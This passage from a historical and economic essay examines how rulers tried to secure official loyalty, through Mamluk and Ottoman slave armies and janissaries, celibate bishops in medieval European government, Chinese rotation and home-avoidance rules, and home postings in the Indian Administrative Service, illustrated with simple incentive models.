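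Mamluks also found ways to provide for the sons they could not promote. The state paid officers with the revenue of land grants that it could revoke. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, uses landholding data to show that land moved out of these temporary grants over the life of the sultanate. One alternative was an endowment for a mosque or school, which Islamic law protected from confiscation, at least in theory. The founder could appoint his descendants to manage it and assign them some of the income. A son barred from inheriting his father's command could still live on his father's wealth, but this left the sultan less land to reward the next generation of soldiers with.

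### The Ottoman levy of boys

The Ottoman sultans could recruit within their own empire. From the late fourteenth century, their officers took boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, in a levy called the devshirme. The officers came every few years and chose healthy boys, usually between about 8 and 18, and generally spared a family's only son. Some parents married their sons off early to make them ineligible, while others saw a chance of advancement and tried to get theirs chosen.

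Most recruits converted, worked for several years on farms in Anatolia while they learned Turkish, and then trained for the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. The most promising went to palace schools, where they studied languages, religion, riding and weapons, and waited on the sultan. They then received posts outside the palace, and the best could become provincial governors or grand vizier. The sultan could execute a member of this slave elite without trial and seize his estate. Suleiman I did both to his closest friend, the grand vizier Ibrahim, in 1536.

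Boys taken in adolescence did not necessarily forget their families. Sokollu Mehmed, born to a Serbian Orthodox family in Bosnia, became grand vizier in 1565. Some years earlier, when he was already a vizier, the government had restored the Serbian patriarchate, and a close relative of his became its first patriarch. Sokollu also placed other relatives in high posts. He may still have served the sultan well, and his knowledge of the Balkans was useful. But his career shows that removing a boy from his village only weakened his outside ties, and that he could renew them once he had favors to offer.

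### From household troops to a hereditary interest

At first, janissaries could not marry during active service. They lived in barracks, and a man with no wife or children was cheaper to keep and easier to send on campaign. Early in the sixteenth century the sultan began to let some of them marry, and by the end of the century marriage was common. Fathers then wanted places in the corps for their sons, and the government enrolled more and more of them, partly as a favour to serving soldiers and partly because long wars with the Habsburgs required more men with muskets. The corps grew from roughly 8,000 in the 1520s to more than 35,000 by 1609. As sons and other freeborn Muslims joined, the devshirme became unnecessary, and it largely died out during the seventeenth century.

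Pay did not keep up with prices, so many janissaries took up trades or opened shops. Some tradesmen bought their way into the corps for its tax exemptions and legal privileges. The corps gradually acquired the outside ties that the recruitment system had been designed to remove. By the eighteenth century, a threat to the corps also threatened many households and workshops in Istanbul.

The soldiers could coerce a sultan before most of this had happened. In 1589, household troops paid in debased coin marched on the palace and demanded the heads of the officials responsible, and Murad III handed them over.

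Osman II, who came to the throne in 1618 at the age of 13, blamed the janissaries for a disappointing campaign against Poland in 1621. The next year he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca. Rumours spread that he really meant to raise a new army in Anatolia and Syria to replace the janissaries. Janissaries and household cavalry revolted in May 1622, restored his uncle Mustafa to the throne and took Osman to a fortress, where the new grand vizier had him strangled. The intended reform gave the soldiers a strong reason to act quickly, since the sultan would be much harder to overthrow once he had another army.

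Selim III met the same difficulty. He built new regiments along European lines, but in 1807 auxiliary troops revolted, the janissaries joined them, and the rebels deposed him. His cousin Mahmud II prepared for years by putting reliable men in senior janissary posts, strengthening the artillery and winning over leading religious scholars. When the janissaries rebelled against another military reform in June 1826, his gunners bombarded their barracks. Thousands died in the fighting and the executions that followed, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

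### Why a corps can do what one soldier cannot

The compliance condition assumes an official decides alone, but a soldier's chance of being punished for mutiny depends on how many others join him.

Suppose a janissary would gain 5 gold coins from a successful mutiny and lose the equivalent of 50 from a failed one. If 20 men rebel, the chance of failure is perhaps 0.9, so his expected loss of 45 coins exceeds his expected gain of 0.5, and he stays in barracks. If 10,000 rebel, the chance of failure might be 0.05, so his expected gain of 4.75 coins exceeds his expected loss of 2.5, and he joins. His greed and loyalty are the same in both cases. The same corps can therefore look obedient for years and then revolt within a day, once each man expects the others to do so.

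Isolation from society made it easier for slave soldiers to revolt together. Soldiers who lived, trained and drew their pay together heard the same rumours and had the same grievances. Janissaries traditionally signalled a revolt to one another by overturning the cauldrons in which they cooked. The sultan's own arrangements helped them coordinate, since he had issued the cauldrons, organised the regiments and gathered them near the palace.

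Slave soldiers could punish a comrade who stayed out of a mutiny. This mattered because a pay rise won by mutiny went to the whole corps, so a selfish soldier would otherwise let others take the risk. His comrades would know he had stayed away, and he had to go on living with them. They could shun him, beat him or deny him a share of the spoils. Scattered provincial governors, each with his own estates and relatives, would have found it much harder to punish a member who held back. In this respect, the soldiers whom rulers had cut off from everyone else were better placed to act together than the men they replaced.

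A ruler can respond by keeping several forces and setting one against another. The Ottomans had provincial cavalry, who lived on revocable grants of revenue, as well as the household troops. Mahmud's artillery saved him in 1826. But rival forces may join together, as the janissaries and household cavalry did against Osman. At Samarra, competition between factions only led to more claimants and more civil war.

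### Loyal ministers and able ones

A ruler can also protect himself by choosing less capable people. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why he might do so even if nobody is loyal or disloyal by nature. In their model, a ruler hires a minister, or vizier, whom an enemy may later invite to join a plot. The vizier compares what the ruler pays him with what he could expect to gain from treason. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the plot will succeed. That skill is useful to the ruler, but it also helps the vizier decide when to betray him.

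A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Half of all plots are strong and succeed if the vizier joins, while the other half are weak and fail regardless. If he stays loyal, the ruler survives and pays him a wage w. If he joins a successful plot he gets 100, and if he joins a failed one he gets nothing, because the ruler kills him. His judgement of whether a plot is strong is correct with probability a. When he thinks a plot is strong, treason is therefore worth 100a to him, and he remains loyal only if

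w ≥ 100a

A mediocre vizier, with a = 0.55, is only slightly better than a coin toss at judging whether a plot will succeed, and he stays loyal for a wage of 55. An able one, with a = 0.9, needs a wage of 90. Unless his ability brings in at least 35 more, the ruler does better with the mediocre man. The ruler could instead pay the able vizier 55 and accept the risk of betrayal. The vizier would then join half of all plots and be right about nine-tenths of those, so 45 plots in every 100 would succeed. A secure ruler who faces one plot in fifty years has a 0.9 per cent risk of being overthrown each year and may think the extra talent worth it. A ruler who faces a plot every other year has a 22.5 per cent risk and probably won't. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to sacrifice competence. They also argue that democracies attract more talent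 partly because a dictator cannot commit himself to punishing failed plotters with anything less than death.

The argument holds only if the same ability makes someone both a good minister and a good judge of plots. A ruler could safely hire a brilliant accountant who was hopeless at court intrigue. The ruler must also know how able the candidates are. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their model a "toy model" and said such models are often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

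Ottoman practice does not fit the model neatly, because the palace schools promoted boys for their talent. The sultans seem to have tried to avoid the trade-off by reducing what an able man could gain from treason. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, builds a later model around subordinates' alternatives to serving the current ruler. Each subordinate decides how loyal to be, which affects whether the dictator survives. A competent subordinate has less reason to be loyal if the next ruler would also want to employ him. A vizier with no estates or powerful family had fewer options than a nobleman, but the next sultan might still employ him, as happened with Sokollu, who served as grand vizier to three successive sultans.

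In Egorov and Sonin's model, a vizier can betray the ruler by helping someone else take power. This fits Ottoman ministers better than the mamluks of Egypt, who took power themselves. Scott Gehlbach, who credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the agent can attempt a coup to become the principal. After 1250, a mamluk commander could realistically hope to become sultan, and his lack of noble birth was no obstacle because the sultan was not of noble birth either.

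### Slave armies and the length of reigns

The most ambitious claim about military slavery is that it made Muslim rulers less secure than European ones for centuries. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compiled data on how long monarchs in Western Europe and the Islamic world stayed in power before 1500. Reigns in the two regions were of similar length in the eighth century. After that, Christian kings ruled longer than Muslim sultans, and the gap grew.

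Length of reign is a rough measure of political stability. If a ruler has a constant 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, the average reign is ten years, and halving the risk doubles the average. But natural deaths also end reigns, so a run of elderly or sickly kings can make a stable state look unstable. A long reign may also be bad for the ruler's subjects.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on landholders to supply soldiers, and these men could bargain over taxes and rights. The resulting limits on a king's power made him less of a threat to his nobles, so they had less reason to overthrow him. A sultan with imported slave soldiers did not need local notables to fight for him and could concede less to them. But he depended on his army, and nobody outside it had much power to defend or restrain him. Blaydes and Chaney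 report empirical evidence linking feudal institutions to stability, and suggest that reliance on mamluks may help explain why the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened parliament against the crown, happened in England and not in Egypt.

The timing fits this theory, since large slave armies appeared in the ninth century, after the period when reigns in the two regions were of similar length. But the regions also differed in many other ways. European monarchies increasingly favoured the eldest son, while in many Muslim dynasties several brothers, uncles or sons of different mothers had a plausible claim. Monogamy probably also reduced the number of rival heirs in Europe. Invaders from the steppe destroyed far more dynasties in the Middle East than in France or England. With only two large regions to compare, it is hard to separate these influences from the effect of slave armies.

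Causation may also run the other way, with insecure rulers turning to slave soldiers. Al-Mu'tasim built his guard after a civil war had shown the danger of regional armies, and al-Salih Ayyub bought his mamluks after other troops deserted him. Such rulers might have had short reigns under any system, and perhaps even shorter ones without slave soldiers.

The European half of the comparison is also open to question, because many medieval historians doubt that "feudalism" describes one coherent system. Arrangements for land and military service varied too much between places and centuries. Broadstreet's *feudalism as a contested concept* uses the paper to illustrate how hard it is to connect social scientists' work with historians'. The criticism does not affect the data on reigns, but it makes the proposed cause harder to identify and date.

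The Ottoman record is hard for either side to explain. Between 1451 and 1566, when the devshirme was at its height, four sultans reigned for an average of almost 29 years, although janissary support helped one of them force his father off the throne. Between 1618 and 1703, six reigns ended in deposition. By then the janissaries had families, trades and allies in the city, and could restrain a sultan much as barons might. These depositions fall outside the period that Blaydes and Chaney studied. They suggest that armed subjects who can limit a ruler make him safer only if they can also enforce those limits without removing him.

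## Celibate clergy in royal service

European kings who relied on landholders for soldiers still needed people to write letters, keep accounts and judge disputes. For much of the Middle Ages they gave this work to clergymen, and German kings also gave bishops tolls, mints and counties to run. Like a court eunuch, a bishop was not supposed to have sons who could succeed him. But he belonged to the church, which had its own head, law and courts.

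### What a cleric offered the king

Clerics were useful to a king because they had usually learned Latin, the language of government records, as boys, and most laymen could not write it. They were also cheap to employ, since the king could reward them with church posts whose income came from church lands.

A bishop's lack of heirs mattered most when he died. A count's son expected to inherit the county, and a king who refused him might have to fight the whole family. A bishop had no heir to claim his office, so the king could choose his successor. If bishops served for 15 years on average, kings could fill each bishopric six or seven times in a century. However, a bishopric kept the lands it received, whereas a count's lands could return to the king if his family died out. A king therefore benefited from his gifts to a bishopric only as long as he could influence who held it next.

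Kings relied on clerics long before the church enforced celibacy. From the late fourth century, Western councils told married priests to abstain from sex, but many kept living with their wives. Hicklin, Patzold and colleagues find that local priests in what is now France had much the same family ties as laypeople. Bishops were stricter, or at least more discreet. Barrow (2018), in *The bishop in the Latin West 600–1100*, describes bishops with legitimate children as relatively unusual. A council in Rome declared priests' marriages invalid only in 1139. Turbulent Priests' *Carolingian views of marriage* explains that the ban on marriage left clerics without legal heirs, though it is hard to date when the ban took hold.

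Popes had their own reasons for wanting priests without heirs. In the mid-tenth century, Bishop Atto of Vercelli complained that married clerics were stripping churches of their property. In *Spiritual heirs and families*, Stone (2018) quotes the historian Robert Moore's view that the later campaign for celibacy was partly an attempt to bring local churches under central control.

Bishops, like eunuchs, had nephews to provide for. Barrow (2019) notes in *Authority and Reform* that an uncle might leave his nephew money or a post at the cathedral. Bishop Salomo I of Constance, for example, raised his great-nephew, who later became bishop of Constance too.

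### Bruno of Cologne

In 953 Otto I of Germany faced a revolt by his son Liudolf and his son-in-law Conrad, the duke of Lotharingia, a region that included much of the Low Countries. Otto's younger brother Bruno became archbishop of Cologne that year, and Otto put him in charge of Lotharingia as well. Bruno held both offices until he died in 965.

Soon afterwards a monk named Ruotger wrote a biography of Bruno. In it, Otto gives a speech crediting his brother with a "royal priesthood". Ruotger also answers critics who asked why a bishop, whose business was the care of souls, had meddled in politics and war. He points to the peace Bruno had brought and insists that everything Bruno did was honourable and useful to the realm. Ruotger probably belonged to a monastery that Bruno had founded, so his praise is not surprising, but his need to defend Bruno suggests that some contemporaries already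 thought the two jobs conflicted.

Historians long treated Bruno as the model for a deliberate policy. In this account, Otto learned from the revolt that he could not trust his relatives and the great lay families. He and his successors, the Ottonian and Salian kings who ruled Germany until 1125, therefore built up the bishops as a counterweight. They trained clerics in the royal chapel, appointed them to bishoprics, and gave them land and governing powers. In return, the bishops housed the travelling court and sent soldiers to the king's wars. Barrow credits Leo Santifaller with coining the name "imperial church system" in 1954, though the idea was older. Clio's *Les relations entre le Saint Empire et la papauté* still presents the imperial church as something the kings built methodically and that made their state more solid.

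### Reuter's challenge

In *The 'Imperial Church System' of the Ottonian and Salian Rulers*, Timothy Reuter (1982) questioned whether the bishops could have done all this, and whether there was any system. Bishops meant to counterbalance the nobility should not have been noblemen themselves, yet about 50 of those elected between 936 and 1106 were related to the ruling house, and another 20 probably were. An earlier historian whom Reuter cites thought that kings often awarded bishoprics to placate powerful families. Such a bishop might have no sons, but he still had brothers and cousins among the nobles he was supposed to counterbalance.

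The evidence for training in the royal chapel is also weaker than it looked. The standard study counted all eight bishops of Würzburg from 941 to 1090 as former royal chaplains, but Reuter finds only two certain cases. The study inferred the other six from contacts with the court or from plausible identifications. If historians assume that a bishop who knew the king had served in his chapel, they will find that most bishops came from the chapel.

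Kings also had trouble punishing bishops. When Archbishop Heribert of Cologne refused to help Henry II besiege a castle in 1020, Henry reportedly went to Cologne to remove him or, failing that, humiliate him. Reuter takes this to show that a king could threaten to depose a bishop but could hardly carry out the threat. Some bishops suffered worse. Duke Henry of Bavaria, another of Otto's brothers, had the archbishop of Salzburg blinded. But the usual penalty was loss of royal favour, which a bishop might buy back. The loss L was therefore smaller for a bishop than for a eunuch or a slave minister.

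Bishops could also fear a local lord more than a distant king. When rivals competed for the throne in 1002, most bishops were undecided at first. The bishops of Constance and Chur backed the nearby duke of Swabia after seeing his side burn and plunder Strasbourg, whose bishop had not supported him.

Reuter also compared Germany with its neighbours and found its arrangement less special than historians had assumed. Bishops in France and Burgundy held similar secular powers, and English kings drew on church troops. Bruno was a poor model because he was the only legitimate son of a king to hold a German bishopric in the period, and Reuter thinks he governed Lotharingia mainly because of his royal blood.

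*Jenseits des Königshofs* (Bihrer and Bruhn 2019) reviews the long debate that followed. Josef Fleckenstein, Egon Boshof and Hartmut Hoffmann continued to speak of a system, while Rudolf Schieffer offered a different model of the imperial church. *L'Église impériale dans la tradition franque* (Grosse 2010) reports that historians now prefer the term church "policy". Grosse argues that the Ottonians followed a practice begun in the West Frankish kingdom, and that only Henry II, who became king in 1002, brought the whole German church under his control.

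Reuter's case against a master plan seems strong, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that kings benefited from officials whose posts did not pass to their sons. Kings could benefit from this without having planned it. The advantage depended on the king's influence over appointments, which the popes began to dispute in the later 1070s.

### A bishop with two masters

For a long time the pope had little hold over German bishops. Barrow calls papal authority before the reforms "rather shadowy". Otto III made his friend Gerbert pope in 999, and in 1046 Henry III had a synod remove three rival claimants to the papacy. Bishops elsewhere could be blunt with popes. Fulbert of Chartres criticised John XVIII because he feared the pope would absolve a nobleman who had attacked some of Fulbert's clerics. Many bishops also welcomed a strong king, because he could protect them from their neighbours.

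This changed when reforming popes gained independence from the emperor while Henry III's son, Henry IV, was still a child. Henry IV then had trouble controlling appointments even before investiture became the central dispute. Investiture was the ceremony in which a king gave a new bishop a staff and ring, the symbols of his spiritual office. Popes came to regard it as an intrusion by a layman.

In January 1076 Henry and most of the German bishops renounced their obedience to Pope Gregory VII. Gregory replied by excommunicating Henry and releasing his subjects from their oaths. Within months many bishops had reconciled with Gregory, and the German princes were threatening to replace Henry unless he obtained absolution. In January 1077 he crossed the Alps to Canossa and did penance before the pope.

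The compliance condition needs an extra term for a bishop in this position. If c is what the pope can make him suffer for obeying the king, he obeys the king only when

g + c ≤ pL + v

Suppose a bishop with no scruples would save 100 silver marks by keeping his knights at home, but doing so carries an even chance of losing royal favour worth 400 marks to him. His expected loss is 200 marks, so he sends the knights. Now the pope threatens to excommunicate anyone who helps the king, and the bishop would pay 150 marks to avoid this. Disobeying the king is now worth 250 marks to him, more than the 200 he expects to lose, so he keeps the knights at home. If the king increased his penalty, the pope could do the same. A bishop whom the church could shelter or later restore to office would also have less to lose by disobeying the king.

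Many bishops stayed loyal to Henry through years of civil war, and some towns had two rival bishops, one for each side. Henry V and Pope Calixtus II settled the dispute in 1122 with the Concordat of Worms. The emperor gave up investiture with ring and staff, but in Germany he could still attend bishops' elections and hand over the bishopric's lands and secular powers with a sceptre, so he kept considerable influence. But the agreement formally recognised that a bishop received one part of his office from the church and another from the ruler.

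### Roger of Salisbury and his nephews

The same quarrel delayed the consecration of Roger, a priest from Normandy who became England's most powerful royal official. He had managed Henry I's household before Henry became king. Henry made him chancellor in 1101 and chose him as bishop of Salisbury the next year, but Anselm, the archbishop of Canterbury, refused to consecrate bishops whom the king had invested. Roger had to wait until 1107, when Henry gave up investing bishops with the ring and staff but kept the right to receive their homage.

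Roger ran much of England's government for the next three decades, including long periods when Henry was in Normandy. He presided over the exchequer, where officials moved counters across a chequered cloth to work out what each sheriff owed. Sheriffs had to appear in person and explain any shortfall, and clerks recorded the results on long rolls of parchment. These regular audits raised p for the sheriffs.

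Roger also advanced his family. One nephew, Alexander, became bishop of Lincoln in 1123. Another, Nigel, became royal treasurer and, in 1133, bishop of Ely. Roger lived with a woman named Matilda of Ramsbury, and a younger Roger, probably their son, became chancellor to the next king, Stephen. Although Roger could not lawfully found a dynasty, he had placed relatives in charge of the king's writing office and treasury, and the family held three bishoprics.

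Stephen had taken the throne in 1135 despite the claim of Henry's daughter, the Empress Matilda. By 1139 he had heard rumours that Roger's family would desert to her, and the bishops were strengthening their castles. In June a brawl broke out at Oxford between their men and another lord's. Stephen used it to justify arresting Roger, Alexander and the younger Roger. Nigel escaped to Roger's castle at Devizes, which surrendered after Stephen threatened to hang the younger Roger outside it. The evidence for a plot is thin, and Roger's rivals at court gained from his fall.

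Stephen then had to justify himself to the church. His brother Henry of Blois, who was bishop of Winchester and the pope's legate, summoned him to a council. According to the chronicler William of Malmesbury, the king's spokesman argued that Stephen had arrested Roger as a royal servant, not as a bishop. The archbishop of Rouen added that church law did not entitle bishops to castles, and that even if it did, they should hand over the keys when the kingdom was in danger. The council broke up without punishing Stephen, and Roger died in December. Roger had been almost as easy to ruin as a court eunuch, although no Roman emperor had to justify the fall of Eutropius to a church council.

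The family recovered under Henry II, who became king in 1154 and brought Nigel back to help restore the exchequer. Nigel's son Richard became treasurer, held the post until the 1190s, and wrote the *Dialogue of the Exchequer*, a handbook on how it worked. The king gained experienced financiers, but he was relying on the kind of family succession that clerical officials were supposed to prevent.

### Becket changes sides

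Thomas Becket, a London merchant's son, became Henry II's chancellor in about 1155. He was a close friend of the king and helped him tax the church heavily for a war in 1159. In 1162 Henry secured his election as archbishop of Canterbury, apparently expecting him to remain chancellor. Becket soon resigned the chancellorship and began opposing the king.

Henry and Becket fell out most seriously over clergymen accused of crimes. A church court could strip a murderer of his clerical status or impose penance, but it could not execute him. In 1164 Henry proposed that a royal court should punish such men after the church had convicted them and removed their clerical status. Becket objected that this punished a man twice for one offence. Henry also wanted to ban appeals to Rome made without his consent. Becket accepted Henry's terms, then changed his mind. That autumn, Henry demanded accounts for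 money Becket had handled as chancellor. Becket appealed to the pope and fled to France, where Henry could not reach him.

He came back in December 1170, after a partial reconciliation, and four of Henry's knights killed him in his cathedral later that month. The murder forced Henry to give up much of what he had wanted. In 1172 he agreed to allow appeals to Rome, and in 1176 he exempted clergymen from trial in royal courts for most crimes.

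Contemporaries disagreed about whether Becket had undergone a religious conversion, and his motives are hard to recover. Becoming archbishop would have changed his calculations in any case. Henry could dismiss a chancellor whenever he liked, but not an archbishop, and an archbishop who surrendered the clergy's privileges would lose the respect of the people he led. But the post cannot be the whole explanation, because Gilbert Foliot, the bishop of London, belonged to the same church and largely sided with the king. Henry had assumed that a man who served him well in one office would do so in another, where the rewards and penalties were different.

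### The church as a rival and a teacher

In *Sacred Foundations*, Anna Grzymala-Busse (2023) argues that the medieval church shaped European states by fighting rulers and by teaching them. Popes saw the emperors as their most dangerous rivals, so they backed competing kings and allied with princes and cities, which helped to keep Germany and Italy divided. Rulers elsewhere had more room to copy the church's chanceries, legal procedures and representative councils. On this view, officials with a second master did far more damage than individual acts of disobedience, because that master could help to break up the state.

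The contrast between England and Germany fits her argument, but popes were only one cause of Germany's divisions. The German princes elected their king, and several dynasties died out without an adult heir. England had effective local government before the reforms began. Becket's quarrel was as bitter as many German ones, but it did not break up the kingdom.

As more laymen learned to read and studied law, kings could adopt clerical methods without relying on clergymen. In 1340 Edward III of England was furious that his government had failed to send him money for his war in France, and he dismissed the bishops who served as his chancellor and treasurer. According to a London chronicle, he swore to appoint only men he could hang if they betrayed him. He chose a layman as chancellor, apparently the first in England, but by 1345 a cleric held the post again.

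## Rotation of officials and bans on serving at home

Even eunuchs, slave soldiers and bishops promoted their relatives. Chinese governments accepted that most officials would have families, and for about two thousand years they tried to keep officials from governing the places where their families lived.

Empires used two rules to limit officials' local ties. A rule of avoidance bans officials from serving in their home area or alongside relatives, which keeps them away from people they already have ties to. Rotation moves officials on after a few years, which limits the new ties they can form. Without rotation, an official posted outside his home area could marry into a local family, buy land and be as entrenched as any native after twenty years. Rotation without avoidance could still let a man spend three years judging lawsuits in the county where his brothers owned half the fields.

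Rotation and bans on serving at home both mainly lower g, the gain from disobeying. An Lushan, the Tang general who rebelled in 755, had held his first frontier command since 742. Earlier Tang emperors had moved frontier commanders regularly, so the commanders had less time to win their soldiers' personal loyalty.

Rotation can also raise p, the chance of detection, because each new official has a reason to inspect what his predecessor left behind. A new Qing magistrate had to check the county's treasury and granary, and became liable for any shortage he failed to report. But his superiors often pressed him to accept a deficit without reporting it, and he could hope his own successor would do the same.

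### From the Han to the Qing

From about the reign of Emperor Wu (141–87 BC), the Han dynasty generally appointed outsiders to govern its commanderies and counties. Two men could still govern each other's home provinces and look after each other's families, so the Later Han court banned such exchanges. It also stopped families related by marriage from supervising one another. In the 170s AD the court tightened the rule again, and so few candidates qualified that posts in two northern provinces stayed vacant for long periods. The scholar Cai Yong asked the emperor to relax the rule.

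Han governors still hired their staff locally. The Sui dynasty (581–618) brought many more local appointments under central control. According to the encyclopaedia article *Rule of avoidance*, Sui local officials could not serve in their place of origin, stayed for only three or four years, and could not bring their parents or any son over fifteen. A grown son could presumably have done business in his father's name.

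The early Ming emperors sent northerners to the south and southerners to the north, but their successors only banned officials from serving in their home province. The Qing kept that ban and in 1703 also barred officials from posts within 500 li (nearly 300 kilometres) of home, even across a provincial border. Government teachers only had to avoid their home prefecture. Close relatives could not serve in the same chain of command, so the junior man usually had to move.

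The rule on relatives spared officials some choices between family and public duty, which Confucian ethics made painful. According to *Bureaucratic Constraints on Nepotism in the Ch'ing Period*, family-centred values made some nepotism more acceptable in China than in certain other societies, although people also had a stock phrase for "robbing the public to help the private". A magistrate might feel he had done wrong if he refused his uncle a favour, but an uncle who lived 500 kilometres away and had no business in the county was less likely to ask for one.

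The Qing also took the choice of county away from most new magistrates. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance*, explain that men awaiting appointment queued together for vacancies and received counties at random. A candidate therefore could not easily arrange a posting to a rich county or one where he had friends. But *Political Geography of Empire*, by Koss, shows that first-time magistrates were more common in routine counties, which had smaller governments, and that the counties the court considered most important seldom got a novice.

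The usual term was about three years. Liu and Zhang collected 9,984 appointments from more than 600 counties between 1736 and 1795, an average of one new magistrate per county every three and a half to four years. If the records omit any appointments, the true average was shorter. Turnover was faster in the nineteenth century, when many magistrates left within two years.

### Inside a Qing county

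A magistrate from Guangdong who took up a post in Shandong might not understand the witnesses in his court. He did not know which families were feuding, which fields flooded or who had stopped paying tax on land they still farmed. He governed through clerks, runners, personal servants and private secretaries, and *Local government in China under the Chʻing* (Chʻü, 1962) devotes a separate chapter to each group.

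The clerks and runners were mostly local. Clerks kept the land registers, wrote out tax bills and drafted legal documents. Runners delivered summonses, made arrests and pressed people to pay their taxes. The government paid them little or nothing, so they lived on fees from anyone who had business with the office. The law limited a clerk to five years, but clerks evaded the limit by changing their names or passing the job to a relative. A clerk who stayed twenty years could work under six or seven magistrates. If a magistrate tried to reform the office, the clerks could wait for him to leave.

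The magistrate brought his servants and private secretaries with him or hired them himself. He needed the secretaries because they specialized in law or taxation, and the examinations had taught him little about either. Many came from the city of Shaoxing in Zhejiang. They checked the clerks' drafts and knew the usual tricks. This gave him a few outsiders to watch the clerks, but they had their own interests. A servant at the gate could charge petitioners for admission, as the Roman chamberlains had done, and secretaries from the same city could settle matters privately with their friends in other offices.

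Chinese scholars knew about this problem. Ye Shi, a Song dynasty writer, complained that clerks had hereditary fiefs although officials no longer did. Such complaints came from the same educated class that blamed eunuchs for the failures of dynasties, and a magistrate whose accounts did not balance had reason to accuse his clerks. Bradly Reed's *Talons and Teeth*, a later study of clerks and runners, is more favourable to them. It describes informal procedures that often broke the law but were highly structured, and that county government could not have functioned without. If that is right, clerks were powerful partly because the magistrate was a temporary stranger with more work than he could do.

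The rule of avoidance also exempted some men who counted as officials. Brown (2025), in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up*, notes that the officials who ranked below the magistrate, and whom the central government had not selected, outnumbered magistrates and often stayed longer. They knew the dialect, the customs and the local balance of power. Brown studies the yin-yang officers, who chose lucky dates for ceremonies, supervised fortune-tellers and sometimes helped with forensic investigations. They had no salary and lived on fees, including payments from the diviners they regulated. In 1903 a vice-prefect in Sichuan reported that yin-yang officers were charging local diviners more than ten times the legal amount. The arrangement gave the government local knowledge at little expense, but it also gave the officers the kind of outside ties that the government would not tolerate in a magistrate.

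A capable outsider could still make some difference. Liu and Zhang report that junior officers were less likely to be suspended or have records of misconduct when their magistrate had passed the higher civil service examinations. They call this suggestive evidence of better management. Fewer records could also mean that these magistrates reported less misconduct, and the result doesn't cover the clerks and runners.

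### Hungry flies

According to Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, the Roman emperor Tiberius (reigned AD 14–37) left governors in their provinces for a long time because he thought those who expected to leave soon would steal faster. He explained this with a fable about a wounded man covered in flies. When a passer-by offered to brush them away, the man begged him not to, because these flies had drunk their fill and were hurting him less than fresh, hungry ones would. Josephus adds that Tiberius sent only two governors to Judaea in twenty-two years. Tacitus gives less flattering reasons, including that Tiberius found new appointments a nuisance.

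The fable assumes that a governor eventually has enough, but even one whose greed has no limit may restrain himself if he expects to stay. Suppose a governor can take 10 talents of silver a year without harming his province. If he seizes livestock and seed grain, he can take 25 in the first year but only 5 in each year after that. Over three years, the harsh policy brings him 35 talents and the moderate one 30, so he ruins the province. Over four years both bring him 40, so he gains from restraint only if he expects to stay for at least five. A governor who expects to leave soon also has little reason to build a dike that takes two years to finish and benefits the farmers for the next fifty.

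Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC, and Cicero prosecuted him for extortion in 70. According to Cicero, Verres boasted that he had set aside the first year's profits for himself, the second year's for his friends and defenders, and the third year's, which were the largest, for his judges. Cicero also said that the number of farmers in the territory of Leontini fell from 84 to 32. He was the prosecutor and wanted to advance his career, so he may have exaggerated his figures. Verres went into exile before the trial was over.

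Verres is the usual example of what a temporary governor will do, but he served for three years instead of the normal one because the man due to replace him was needed elsewhere. The extra time made his abuses worse, though he could not have counted on it when he arrived. If he had to bribe his judges, the threat of prosecution also gave him a reason to steal more. Long postings did not guarantee good government either. Pontius Pilate, one of Tiberius's two governors of Judaea, ruled for ten years and lost his post after his troops killed a group of Samaritans.

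The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu proposed almost the opposite of China's existing system. He wanted to choose magistrates from within 1,000 li, so that they would know local conditions, and test them over several years. Those who succeeded would keep their counties for life and could nominate a son or younger brother to follow them. Gu thought a magistrate would look after the fields and granaries if he regarded them as his family's. His plan would have given magistrates more reason to care about their counties' future than short terms did. But it would also have recreated the hereditary local power that emperors feared, and no dynasty adopted it.

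A lifelong career can partly make up for short postings, because the ruler can still reward or punish an official after he has moved. This works only if the ruler can tell which official caused the result. The Qing treated a plague of locusts as proof of a magistrate's negligence, and the rules called for his dismissal. *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates* uses personnel records from 1830 to 1912 to show that an infestation did make a magistrate more likely to leave government service. Blame was harder to assign for floods, droughts, epidemics and famines, and of these only famine had the same effect. The state enforced these rules before 1880 but not afterwards. A magistrate thus had good reason to kill locusts, but less reason to repair a dike that would probably hold until he moved on.

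Short tenures remain common. The Communist Party's provincial heads in China have an official term of five years, but their average tenure was 1.6 years in 2021, down from 4.5 in 1985, according to figures from the political scientist Cheng Li reported in the Taipei Times (2022). President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign accelerated the decline, so some of the turnover came from punishing officials and filling their posts, not from planned rotation.

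It is less certain how much frequent moves harm public services. *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (Bhavnani and Lee, 2017) cites a study by Iyer and Mani of India's senior civil servants, which found that transfers had no effect on the provision of public goods, despite many complaints from officials and journalists. But these civil servants spent an average of only sixteen months in each post. When most postings are short, there are few long ones to compare them with, so an average stay of five or ten years might still lead officials to behave differently.

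### Home postings in the Indian Administrative Service

India provides a better test of avoidance than imperial China, because it keeps only some officials from serving at home. The elite Indian Administrative Service (IAS) has several thousand officers. It recruits them by national examination and assigns each to one state for life. During the period that economists have studied, it reserved about a third of each state's vacancies for people from that state. In 2006, 87 of the 89 recruits asked for their home state.

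In *Organization of the State*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021) asked whether officers who got their wish to serve at home performed worse. Comparing them directly with other officers is misleading, because the service gave priority to recruits with better examination results. The officers posted home had ranked 11 places higher on average, so their talent could hide any harm from local ties.

The assignment rule made it possible to avoid this problem. The service ranked recruits who wanted to serve in their home state against others from the same state and caste category in the same year. A recruit with no rival in his group was about 23 percentage points more likely to be assigned home than a similar recruit with one or more. Whether anyone else from his group passed that year was largely luck.

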